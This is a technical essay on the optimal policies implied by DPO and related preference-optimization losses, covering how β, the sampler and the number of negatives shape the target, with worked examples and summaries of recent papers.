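The target above is the best policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$, under the RLHF objective with reward $r = \log(p/q)$. The negative expected reward under $\pi$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$, since the $\log \pi$ terms cancel. Minimizing this difference draws the policy towards the positives and away from the negatives. The objective also adds $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the only term that $\beta$ scales, which ties the policy to the reference model.

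The ratio form of DPO's optimum from Kim and colleagues leads to the same place. It requires the odds that the data put response $a$ over response $b$. When the draws are independent, $a$ is the winner and $b$ the loser with probability $p(a)\,q(b)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p(b)\,q(a)$. The odds are therefore

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)} = \frac{p(a)/q(a)}{p(b)/q(b)}.$$

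Raising this to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplying by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$ gives $\pi(a)/\pi(b)$ for the target. The odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$ equal the odds of $a$ over $c$, so these odds cannot form cycles, as judged preferences can.

Kim and colleagues go on to show that DPO's loss is one of a large family with the same optimum. Let $R = e^{-(s(y_w) - s(y_l))}$, which is the policy's estimate of the odds against the observed winner. DPO's loss is $\log(1 + R)$. Another member of the family is $R + \log R$. If the data put $a$ over $b$ with probability $P$, the expected value of this second loss on the pair is

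$$P\,(R + \log R) + (1-P)\left(\frac{1}{R} - \log R\right),$$

with derivative $(1 + 1/R)\,(P - (1-P)/R)$. This is zero at $R = (1-P)/P$, exactly where DPO's loss has its minimum. What differs is how strongly each pair affects training along the way. In dialogue experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that other members of the family gave both higher win rates and more varied text than DPO. Had all the runs reached the shared optimum, there would have been nothing to compare, so at least some of them must have stopped short of it.

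Won and colleagues start from the policy they want and work out the negatives. If the positives come from the reference model and the wanted policy is $\pi^*$, the rejected responses should follow

$$q(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

Putting $p = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the target and solving for $q$ gives the same expression. If the positives come from another distribution $p$, the numerator becomes $p(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}$. When $p = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta = 1$, the rejected distribution, the reference model and the target are equally spaced, in that order, along a straight line in log probabilities.

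In the example with A, B and C, suppose that the positives come from the reference model, $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, and that we want the policy to be $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. At $\beta = 1$, the negatives have to be mostly A, with probabilities of about $(0.77, 0.18, 0.05)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the required probabilities are about $(0.53, 0.29, 0.18)$, which are hard to distinguish from the reference model's without a large sample. So at this $\beta$, a slight difference between the distributions of positives and negatives is enough to make the policy prefer C to A, when the reference model prefers A.

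The synthetic test of this result used 32 possible outputs and $\beta = 1$. The target was a flatter or sharper version of a random reference distribution, and DPO got closer to it than four rival methods did. This confirms the algebra, but because the data were built to suit DPO's loss, it is little evidence of which method is better on ordinary data. The result is hard to use on a real model because, as Won and colleagues acknowledge, sampling the ideal negatives requires already knowing the target policy.

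### What β does when the reference model is the sampler

The simplest case, and a common one, takes the negatives from the reference model. With $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ the target becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 - 1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the reference model cancels and the target is $p$, as Pan and colleagues point out. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is proportional to $p^{10}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{9}$. The targets for the three responses, whose density ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, are as follows.

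| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.184 | 0.767 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 0.00016 | 0.99984 |

C makes up half of the positives, but at DPO's default setting the policy assigns it 99.98% of the probability. C's weight is $2.5^{10}$ (about 9,537) times its reference probability of 0.2, or about 1,907, while B's weight is 0.3.

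People usually describe $\beta$ as the strength of a penalty for leaving the reference model. With a fixed reward that is accurate. Here the reward is $\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is itself higher for responses that the reference model rarely gives. The minimization from Pan and colleagues makes the effect visible, since with $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ it reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) - (1 - \beta)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

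For any $\beta$ below 1, the second term has a minus sign, so moving away from the reference model lowers the total. The remaining penalty only slows this movement. If a developer wanted training to end at $p$ with $\beta = 0.1$, the negatives would have to come from a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{0.1}\, p^{0.9}$. In the example, this distribution is $(0.22, 0.31, 0.47)$, which is nearly the same as the positive distribution.

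The same example shows that the probability of the preferred responses, which often falls during DPO training, can fall even when training reaches the exact optimum. B is the preferred response in 30% of the data, but the target at $\beta = 0.1$ gives it a probability of 0.016%. Averaged over the positives, the log-probability is $-1.30$ under the reference model and $-6.11$ under the target. The policy in this example concentrates its probability on fewer responses. Won and colleagues instead attribute the fall to the policy spreading its probability over more responses, which may happen in real models.

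In practice, DPO models don't behave like the last row of the table, which gives essentially one answer to each prompt. One reason is limited capacity. Another is that training usually ends early, and the first steps follow a different quantity from the density ratio. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the gradient at the start of DPO, when the policy equals the reference model and every pair has the same weight of 1/2. This gradient is proportional to the average gradient on the chosen responses minus the average gradient on the rejected ones. If each score could move freely, the first step would therefore change it in proportion to $p(y) - q(y)$, which is $-0.3$ for A, 0 for B and $0.3$ for C. B's score would not change in that step, even though the target nearly eliminates B.

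For a rare response, the density ratio can be large even when the difference is tiny. A response with $p = 10^{-6}$ and $q = 10^{-9}$ has a ratio of 1,000 but a difference of only about one in a million, and a short run will hardly change its probability. I expect the formula to predict which way a response's probability moves in the long run better than it predicts the probability at a particular checkpoint.

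### The likelihood view

Chen, Liu and colleagues reach the softmax loss from maximum likelihood. They define a model

$$f(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{s(y)}}{Z_f} = \frac{q(y)}{Z_f} \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad Z_f = \sum_y q(y)\, e^{s(y)},$$

and fit it to the positives. The part of the negative log-likelihood that depends on the policy is $-s(y^+) + \log Z_f$. The sum $Z_f$ runs over all possible texts, but it is also the average of $e^{s}$ over responses from the sampler, so a handful of samples can estimate it. Averaging over the positive and the $K$ negatives turns the expression into

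$$-s(y^+) + \log \frac{1}{K+1}\left(e^{s(y^+)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s(y_k)}\right),$$

which is the softmax loss apart from the constant $-\log(K+1)$. On this view, a rejected response need not be bad. It is a sample for estimating a normalizing constant.

The loss fits $f$ to the positives, but responses to users are sampled from the policy $\pi$. The two distributions are identical when $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta = 1$, because $q\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$ then reduces to $\pi$. Otherwise they generally differ. With unlimited data, $f$ converges to $p$, and solving $q\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta \propto p$ for $\pi$ gives the target formula again. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, $f$ is exactly $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, while the policy gives C nearly every time.

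Chen, Liu and colleagues assume that the positives are sampled from the optimal policy of the reward objective, and they present the loss as a way to estimate that policy. This is true of $f$, but it is true of the trained policy only in the special case. A developer could approximately sample from $f$ by drawing many responses from $q$ and picking one with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, but in ordinary use, responses are sampled from $\pi$.

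### When the sampler is not the reference model

At $\beta = 1$ the target is $p(y)$ times $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q(y)$, normalized. Any mismatch between the reference model and the sampler therefore remains in the policy as an unintended factor. The table varies only the sampler, with $p$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fixed. Each entry gives the values for A, B and C.

| Sampler q | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
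|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Older model (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.09, 0.28, 0.63 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Uniform (1/3 each) | 0.34, 0.31, 0.34 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 |
| Mostly C (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 |
| Same as the positives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

When the negatives come from an older model, the policy overshoots and gives C 63%, more than its share of the positives. The reference model has already moved from A towards C since the older version, and the density ratio $p/q$ contains the same movement, so the target includes it twice. This setup arises when developers reuse a stock of rejected responses after updating the reference model.

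Negatives sampled from the reference model can still follow a different distribution from the reference probabilities, because developers often generate responses at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. If a temperature of 0.6 raises the reference probabilities to the power $1/0.6$ before rescaling, the sampler in the example becomes $(0.61, 0.26, 0.13)$ and the target at $\beta = 1$ gives C about 60%. For long texts, the effect on whole responses is more complicated because the rescaling happens at every token, but the sampler's distribution still differs from the reference.

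In the row where the sampler produces mostly C, C is also the most common positive. But the sampler produces C even more often than the source of the positives does, so its density ratio is only 0.71. The policy therefore moves away from C, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 97% of the time. A strong sampler can likewise push the policy away from good answers if it already produces them more often than the source of the positives does.

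A weaker sampler can help for the same reason. Suppose that a student model answers 80% of some arithmetic problems correctly, the source of the positives 70%, and the sampler 40%, and treat all correct answers as one response and all wrong answers as another. The density ratios of source to sampler are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for correct and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for wrong. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the student's odds of a correct answer by 1.75/0.5 = 3.5, from 4 to 14, which raises its accuracy to 93%. Imitating the positives would lower its accuracy to 70%.

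*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after it was trained to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over those from a 1-billion-parameter one. Both Llama models were worse at GSM8K than the Tülu model, and supervised fine-tuning on their answers hurt its performance. The formula explains how this is possible. It also implies that training amplifies every difference between the two sources, so if the larger model also writes longer answers, the target will favour length along with correctness.

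However, the experiment fits the formula only loosely. The Llama answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so each source had a single answer to each prompt. The density ratio for any one prompt is therefore infinite or zero unless the two answers are the same. The ratio is meaningful here only for features that recur across many prompts, such as correct arithmetic.

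A sampler can miss a region that the positives cover. If it never produces C, say $q = (0.6, 0.4, 0)$, then C occurs only as a positive. Raising C's score always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the policy moves towards giving C every time. A larger $\beta$ slows this but does not change the limit. If the sampler misses two responses that occur as positives, the two are never compared with each other, so their relative probabilities depend on the starting point and the course of training.

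Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step does not change the probability of responses that neither source produces. However, their proof assumes that each response's log-ratio can move independently, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that real training can shift probability to such responses.

### Experiments on chosen and rejected quality

Pan and colleagues tested how much the chosen and rejected responses each matter. They also used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, with $\beta = 0.1$. They collected five responses to each prompt from two public datasets, and a reward model ranked the five from best to worst. They then built datasets that either fixed the chosen response at the best rank and varied the rejected one, or fixed the rejected response at the worst rank and varied the chosen one. The table gives the win rate on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for judges' preference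 for long answers. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. The size of the changes doesn't explain the gap, because the chosen responses improved by about 4 points of reward on average, while the rejected ones worsened by more, about 5.3.

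Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response has no steady effect, but their UltraFeedback results are less clear-cut. As the rejected responses get better, scores on AlpacaEval, a general-knowledge test and an instruction-following test all fall slightly at every step.

A better chosen response also widens the quality gap within the pair, so a second set of experiments was meant to separate the two effects. With the gap roughly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. With identical chosen responses and different rejected ones, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. These last two differences are too small to rely on, because when Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a closely related 8-billion-parameter model with DPO three times, the AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation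 of 2.5 points. In a third comparison, which the paper describes as holding chosen quality constant, a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the average rewards of the chosen responses differed by 0.6 in one case and 1.4 in the other.

The target formula alone does not predict this asymmetry, because doubling $p(y)$ has the same effect as halving $q(y)$. Pan and colleagues argue that two rejected distributions can differ greatly where the chosen responses are rare and still lead to similar policies, because the density ratio there is small for both. This explains well why "low" and "worst" rejected responses give similar results. It is less convincing for "high" ones, which should overlap much more with the best responses.

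The experiments' design may matter more. A reward model ranked all five responses to each prompt, so the chosen response outscored the rejected one whichever levels the researchers picked, and the two were not independent draws from $p$ and $q$. For judged pairs, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's optimum is unique but generally has no closed formula. The experiments are good evidence about how to build a dataset of ranked responses, but only weak evidence for or against the density ratio.

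They also do not establish Pan and colleagues' inference that a model cannot become much better than its chosen responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ their formula can put nearly all the probability on the response with the highest density ratio, and if that response is the best of the positives, the policy will be better than the average positive. Training on the Llama pairs improved the same starting model even though the chosen answers were worse than its own.

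## Why a policy cannot simply absorb the log K shift

In word2vec the $-\log K$ in the optimum does no harm, because every dot product can drop by $\log K$ while the gaps between them stay the same. A policy's scores cannot all drop together. Since $s(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the policy's probabilities are $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$, and they must sum to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta} = 1.$$

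The average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses is therefore always 1, so if some scores are below zero, others must be above it. With $K = 4$, the best scores for A, B and C under the summed sigmoid loss were $-2.30$, $-1.39$ and $-0.47$. No policy could have those scores if A, B and C were the only possible outputs, because all three are negative.

### Where the missing probability goes

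Take $\beta = 1$ and let the reference model be the sampler, so that $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The optimal score $\log(p/q) - \log K$ then gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{K q(y)} = \frac{p(y)}{K}.$$

These probabilities add up to $1/K$. The remaining $1 - 1/K$ must go to outputs that almost never appear in the data. With $K = 4$, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125, and gives the remaining 0.75 to other outputs.

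A language model gives every text some probability, so the sampler could in principle produce those other outputs. The loss would then penalize them, but only very slightly. Suppose a fourth output, a line of gibberish, has a reference probability of one in a million and is never a positive. It adds $-Kq \log \sigma(-s) = Kq \log(1 + \pi/q)$ to the expected loss. At $\pi = 0.75$ this is $4 \times 10^{-6} \times \log 750{,}001$, or about 0.00005. The loss on A, B and C is 2.29 at this policy, compared with 3.13 at $\pi = p$. So a model that produces gibberish three times out of four has a much lower loss than one that reproduces the positives exactly.

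If the model could produce only A, B and C, the surplus would have to stay among them. Minimizing the loss numerically under that constraint gives about $(0.06, 0.10, 0.84)$, with a loss of 2.86. Nearly all the surplus goes to C because C is the rarest negative, so extra probability there increases the loss least. The shift therefore distorts the policy even when no other outputs can take the surplus.

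### Other values of β

For general $\beta$, with $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as before, the optimal scores require $\pi(y) = q(y)\,(p(y)/(Kq(y)))^{1/\beta}$. The total probability they require is

$$M = K^{-1/\beta} \sum_y q(y) \left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The sum is closely related to the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of order $a$ from $q$ to $p$ is

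$$D_a(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{a-1} \log \sum_y q(y) \left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{a}.$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1, and a larger $a$ gives more weight to the responses with the highest density ratios. With $a = 1/\beta$, the sum in $M$ equals $e^{(1/\beta - 1) D_{1/\beta}(p \| q)}$. Setting $M = 1$, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\log K = (1 - \beta)\, D_{1/\beta}(p \,\|\, q).$$

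At this value of $K$, a policy can match the scores exactly. If $K is larger, some probability moves to other outputs, and if $K$ is smaller, the scores require probabilities that sum to more than 1. The table gives $M$ for the running example.

| β | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K at which M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 1,908 | 1.86 | 0.002 | 2.13 |

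At $\beta = 0.1$, increasing the number of negatives from two to four reduces the required total from almost twice the available probability to almost nothing. No whole number of negatives makes the total exactly 1.

When the total is above 1, a policy cannot give every response its best score. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 1$, C's best score is 0.92, but C's probability cannot exceed 1, so its score cannot exceed $0.1 \log(1/0.2) = 0.16$. Among real policies, the loss is lowest at about $(0.00, 0.11, 0.89)$. On the same data, the softmax loss is lowest when C has probability 99.98%, so the two losses have different targets even with a single negative and no $\log K$ shift.

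Whole responses can be much easier to tell apart than A, B and C. If two sources differ by a Rényi divergence of 0.1 per token, independently at each token, their divergence over 100 tokens is 10. At $\beta = 0.1$ the critical $K$ is then $e^9$, or about 8,100, so a handful of negatives would not cause a leak. The leak matters most when the sampler is already close to the positives, or when $\beta = 1$, where the critical $K$ is 1 however different the sources are.

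### What the softmax loss leaves open

The softmax loss neither requires nor prevents a leak, because it depends on the policy only through the ratios between the probabilities of the responses being compared. If the data contain only responses A, B and C, a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125 and puts the remaining 0.75 on gibberish.

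Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove this for DPO in general in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimizes the loss, so does any policy that multiplies its probabilities on the responses the data can contain by a common factor and distributes the remaining probability over other responses in any way. The softmax target of the previous section avoids this ambiguity only because it assumes that $p$ and $q$ cover every response. With unlimited data from a sampler that can produce anything, the gibberish would eventually appear as a negative, and its score would have to fall. But a real dataset has only a few responses per prompt, so almost every possible text is missing from it.

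Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call the problem likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They point out that if both the winner and the loser have become less likely by the time the gap between them is wide, nothing in DPO's loss raises their likelihoods again.

To find the source of the problem, Guo and colleagues split DPO's loss into two parts whose gradients add up to the original gradient. The first part raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how far its win rate is above or below half. The second ignores the labels and penalizes any difference between the scores of two responses. Ordinary DPO computes this penalty only on the labelled pairs, but because it needs no labels, it could instead run over all possible responses. Guo and colleagues prove that any optimum of that version has definite probabilities. The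 ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is the same for all responses that are missing from the data or win exactly half the time, and it is higher for responses that win more often and lower for those that win less often.

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so their method, PRO, treats all the missing responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which can be computed without extra sampling. In the version for pairs, PRO also compares each labelled response with the hyper response and counts the comparison as a tie. In the running example, gibberish whose probability rose from one in a million to 0.75 would have a score of 13.5, and the ties would penalize the large gaps between that score and those of A, B and C. With real text, the labelled responses are long and individually very unlikely,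 so the hyper response has nearly all the probability both before and after training. Its score therefore stays close to zero, and each tie pulls the labelled response's score towards zero. Lowering the winner's and loser's scores by the same amount, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged, now raises the loss.

### The falling probability of chosen responses

The chosen response can become less likely during DPO training because the policy can move probability to responses outside the pair. This does not explain why it would, since the loss could be just as low if the chosen and rejected responses both became more likely.

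The summed sigmoid loss, by contrast, can require a fall. At $\beta = 1$ with $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average score of the positives at the optimum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - \log K\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \log K,$$

and at $\beta = 1$ the score is simply the change in log-probability. In the running example the KL divergence is 0.27. With one negative the positives become more likely on average, by 0.27. With two they become less likely by 0.42, and with four by 1.11. Scoring each response separately is therefore not enough to protect the chosen responses. The total weights on positives and negatives also matter.

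When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one DPO step on a full dataset, the probability of many winners fell. They attribute this to similarities between responses, since an update meant for one response also changes others like it. They prove that if each response's score could move independently, a gradient step would raise the probability of any response whose win rate in the data exceeds the win rate implied by the current policy. A response that appears once, as a winner, has an observed win rate of 1, and the policy's estimate is always below 1, so the response would rise at every step. When they trained on a single pair, the winner did rise and the loser fell, while unrelated responses hardly moved. But a response similar in meaning to the winner also rose, even though it was not in the data.

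Guo and colleagues looked for the consequences in generated text by training Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons between assistant replies. During DPO training at $\beta = 0.1$, the responses became much longer and won fewer comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses. With PRO, both measures stayed near their values at the first evaluation. This fits the idea that DPO had moved probability to outputs unlike the training data, but length is indirect evidence. KTO, a method that scores desired and undesired responses separately, also more than doubled the average length over the run. KTO's loss is sensitive to the absolute level, so DPO's insensitivity to it cannot be the only cause of the lengthening.

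### Equal weights in NCA

One way to remove the shift is to give the positives and the negatives the same total weight. NCA, the sigmoid-type method from Chen, He and colleagues, does this for $K$ responses with ratings $r_1, \dots, r_K$, where $K$ is now the total number of responses. Each response counts partly as a positive, with weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},$$

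and partly as a negative, with weight $1/K$. The constant $\alpha$ determines how sharply the weights favour the highest rating. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ w_i \log \sigma(s_i) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-s_i) \right].$$

Both sets of weights sum to 1. InfoNCA, the softmax counterpart, uses the same $w_i$ as soft labels in a cross-entropy with $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$.

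If the scores on one prompt could vary freely, NCA's optimum would be $s_i = \log(K w_i)$, by the same algebra as for the sigmoid loss. The highest-rated response has a weight of at least $1/K$, so its optimal score is never negative. With two responses, as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the winner's weight approaches 1 and its optimal score approaches $\log 2$, while the loser's optimal score goes to minus infinity. DPO, which is the same as InfoNCA in this case, only requires the gap between the two scores to grow.

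Chen, He and colleagues prove that NCA's optimum is the intended policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$ normalized. But the proof divides the positive weights by the true average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the reference model's responses. Their training loss instead divides by the sum over the $K$ responses, which changes the target when $K$ is small.

To see by how much, write $h(y) = e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, and suppose that all $K$ responses are independent samples from the reference model. A response $y$ enters the loss with negative weight $1/K$ and with a positive weight that depends on the other samples $Y_2, \dots, Y_K$. The expected loss is lowest when

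$$e^{s(y)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\, h(y)}{h(y) + h(Y_2) + \dots + h(Y_K)}\right].$$

As $K$ grows, this approaches $h(y)$ divided by its true average, as intended. With few samples, $h(y)$ makes up a large part of its own denominator, which pulls high values down. The right side can never exceed $K$. In the running example, let the ratings be such that the intended policy is $p$, which means $h = (0.4, 1, 2.5)$. At $\beta = 1$, working through every possible sample gives these targets:

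| Responses per prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

With two responses per prompt, the policy still prefers A to C, the reverse of the intended order. So NCA's target is not exact at small $K$. But the probabilities sum to 1 in every row. The weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and the samples are interchangeable, so each weight averages $1/K$, and the average of $e^{s}$ under the reference model is exactly 1.

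InfoNCA uses the same normalized weights, but it also normalizes its predictions in the same way, so scores of $r/\alpha$ plus a constant match the soft labels on every set of samples at once. It therefore gives the correct proportions for any $K \geq 2$ but leaves the total undetermined.

The value of $\beta$ is a more serious obstacle. NCA's derivation defines the policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s}$, which is the case $\beta = 1$, but the experiments used 0.01 on one dataset and 0.1 on another. At the derived optimum, the average of $e^{s}$ under the reference model is 1, whereas for any actual policy the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ is 1. When $\beta$ is below 1, $x^{1/\beta}$ is a convex function of $x$, so both averages can be 1 only if every score is zero, which makes the policy identical to the reference model. In the running example with unlimited responses per prompt, NCA is the same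 as the sigmoid loss with one negative. At $\beta = 0.1$ it therefore requires 1,908 times the available probability and ends at the compromise of 89% for C.

Still, the likelihood curves move in the direction that Chen, He and colleagues predicted. They trained Mistral models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, rated by GPT-4, and on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell under DPO and InfoNCA and rose under NCA. I think the optimum for a single prompt explains this better than the theorem does. In a finite dataset, NCA gives each winner a positive target score, even if no policy can match the targets for all the prompts exactly.

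Preserving the winner's likelihood seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. On UltraInteract, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests from 24.5 to 25.5, and NCA raised it to 35.7. With the larger 8×7B model, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. But on UltraFeedback, InfoNCA scored slightly higher than NCA on both tests of general instruction-following. On the same dataset, Guo and colleagues found NCA behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (17.2 to 18.4, corrected for length) but ahead on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions (26.4 to 19.2). Chen, He and colleagues suggest that NCA helps with reasoning because the preferred response there is often the correct answer, so it is worth staying close to.

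### The sampling ratio inside the sigmoid

The other correction keeps the sum over negatives and puts $\log K$ into the classifier, as Gutmann and Hyvärinen did. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, apply it to the setting of SPIN. The previous iteration's model, which supplies the negatives, is also the reference model, and $\beta$ is 1. With $K$ generated responses for each human one, their loss is

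$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - \log K\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(\log K - s(y_k)\big)\right].$$

This is the summed sigmoid loss with $s - \log K$ in place of $s$. Its optimum therefore satisfies $s - \log K = \log(p/q) - \log K$, or $s = \log(p/q)$. Since $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is $p$ for every $K$, which Wang and colleagues prove differently. A policy can meet this requirement because $p$ sums to one, which leaves no probability to assign elsewhere.

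The correction also changes the first training step. With $K = 4$ and all scores at zero, the push on each of the five responses is 1/2 without the correction. With it, the push is $1 - \sigma(-\log 4) = 4/5$ on the positive and $\sigma(-\log 4) = 1/5$ on each negative, as under the softmax loss.

Wang and colleagues published curves of the reward, which here is the score $s$, for Mistral-7B trained on 50,000 prompts from the Ultrachat200k dataset. In the first iteration, SPIN lowered the rewards of both the human and the generated responses, and the gap grew because the generated ones fell faster. SPACE raised the rewards of the human responses and lowered those of the generated ones. SPACE also did better than SPIN on benchmarks. These experiments, however, used one generated response for each human one, so $\log K$ was zero and the loss was the plain sigmoid loss with one negative. The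 curves are therefore evidence for scoring the two kinds of response separately, not for the correction.

In the next two iterations, the rewards of the human responses oscillated near zero while those of the generated responses kept falling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a potential optimum and was exploring around it. The growing gap is evidence against this. If the previous iteration had reached $p$, the new negatives would follow the same distribution as the positives, so the best score for every response would be zero and there would be no gap to learn. Either the policy had not reached $p$, or it was learning to recognize the particular human responses, which it saw twice in each iteration.

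### Why training may miss the optimum

The derivations let the score of each response move on its own, subject at most to the sum of the probabilities. In a network, responses share parameters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out what this does to a single pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser with respect to the network's parameters, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the strengths with which the loss pushes the winner up and the loser down. For very small steps, the winner changes at the rate

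$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi(y_w) = d_w \|g_w\|^2 - d_l\, \langle g_w, g_l \rangle.$$

The second term usually lowers the winner's probability. Gradients for two answers to the same prompt usually point in partly the same direction, so pushing down the loser's probability also pushes down the winner's. The winner's probability falls overall when $d_w/d_l$ is less than $\rho\,\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

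DPO pushes both responses equally hard, so $d_w/d_l$ is always 1. If the loser's gradient is twice as long as the winner's and the cosine between them is 0.6, the threshold is 1.2, so the winner falls. Under the sigmoid loss with one negative, the ratio starts at 1 but changes because the push on the loser weakens as its score drops. When the winner's score is 0 and the loser's is $-2$, the pushes are 0.50 and 0.12, a ratio of about 4. This may explain why a sigmoid loss can keep the winner from falling further after an early dip.

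Suppose there are $K$ negatives, all the gradients are equally long, and each negative's gradient has cosine $\rho$ with the positive's. Then, by the same formula, the positive changes at a rate proportional to $d_w - K d_l\, \rho$. The table gives the starting values for four negatives.

| Loss | Push on the positive | Push on each negative | Positive falls if ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, summed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
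| Sigmoid, averaged | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 |
| SPACE | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Softmax | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so under these assumptions only the plain summed loss lowers the positive's probability at the first step. The shift that leaks probability at the optimum is therefore harmful from the start, so a short training run does not avoid the harm.

Overlapping gradients also make the exact leak in the first example unlikely. When training lowers the probability of the negatives, it also lowers the probability of similar outputs that are absent from the data. The network's shared parameters determine where the released probability goes. It need not go to gibberish that the sampler never produces, even though the loss would be lowest there, and a few thousand training steps are unlikely to move it to that optimum.

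In experiments on Mistral-7B, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the likelihoods of both winner and loser, while the sigmoid loss with one negative lowered the loser's without lowering the winner's much. The sigmoid loss has a separate term for each response, but so does DDRO, which failed to preserve the winner's likelihood on Pythia-2.8B.

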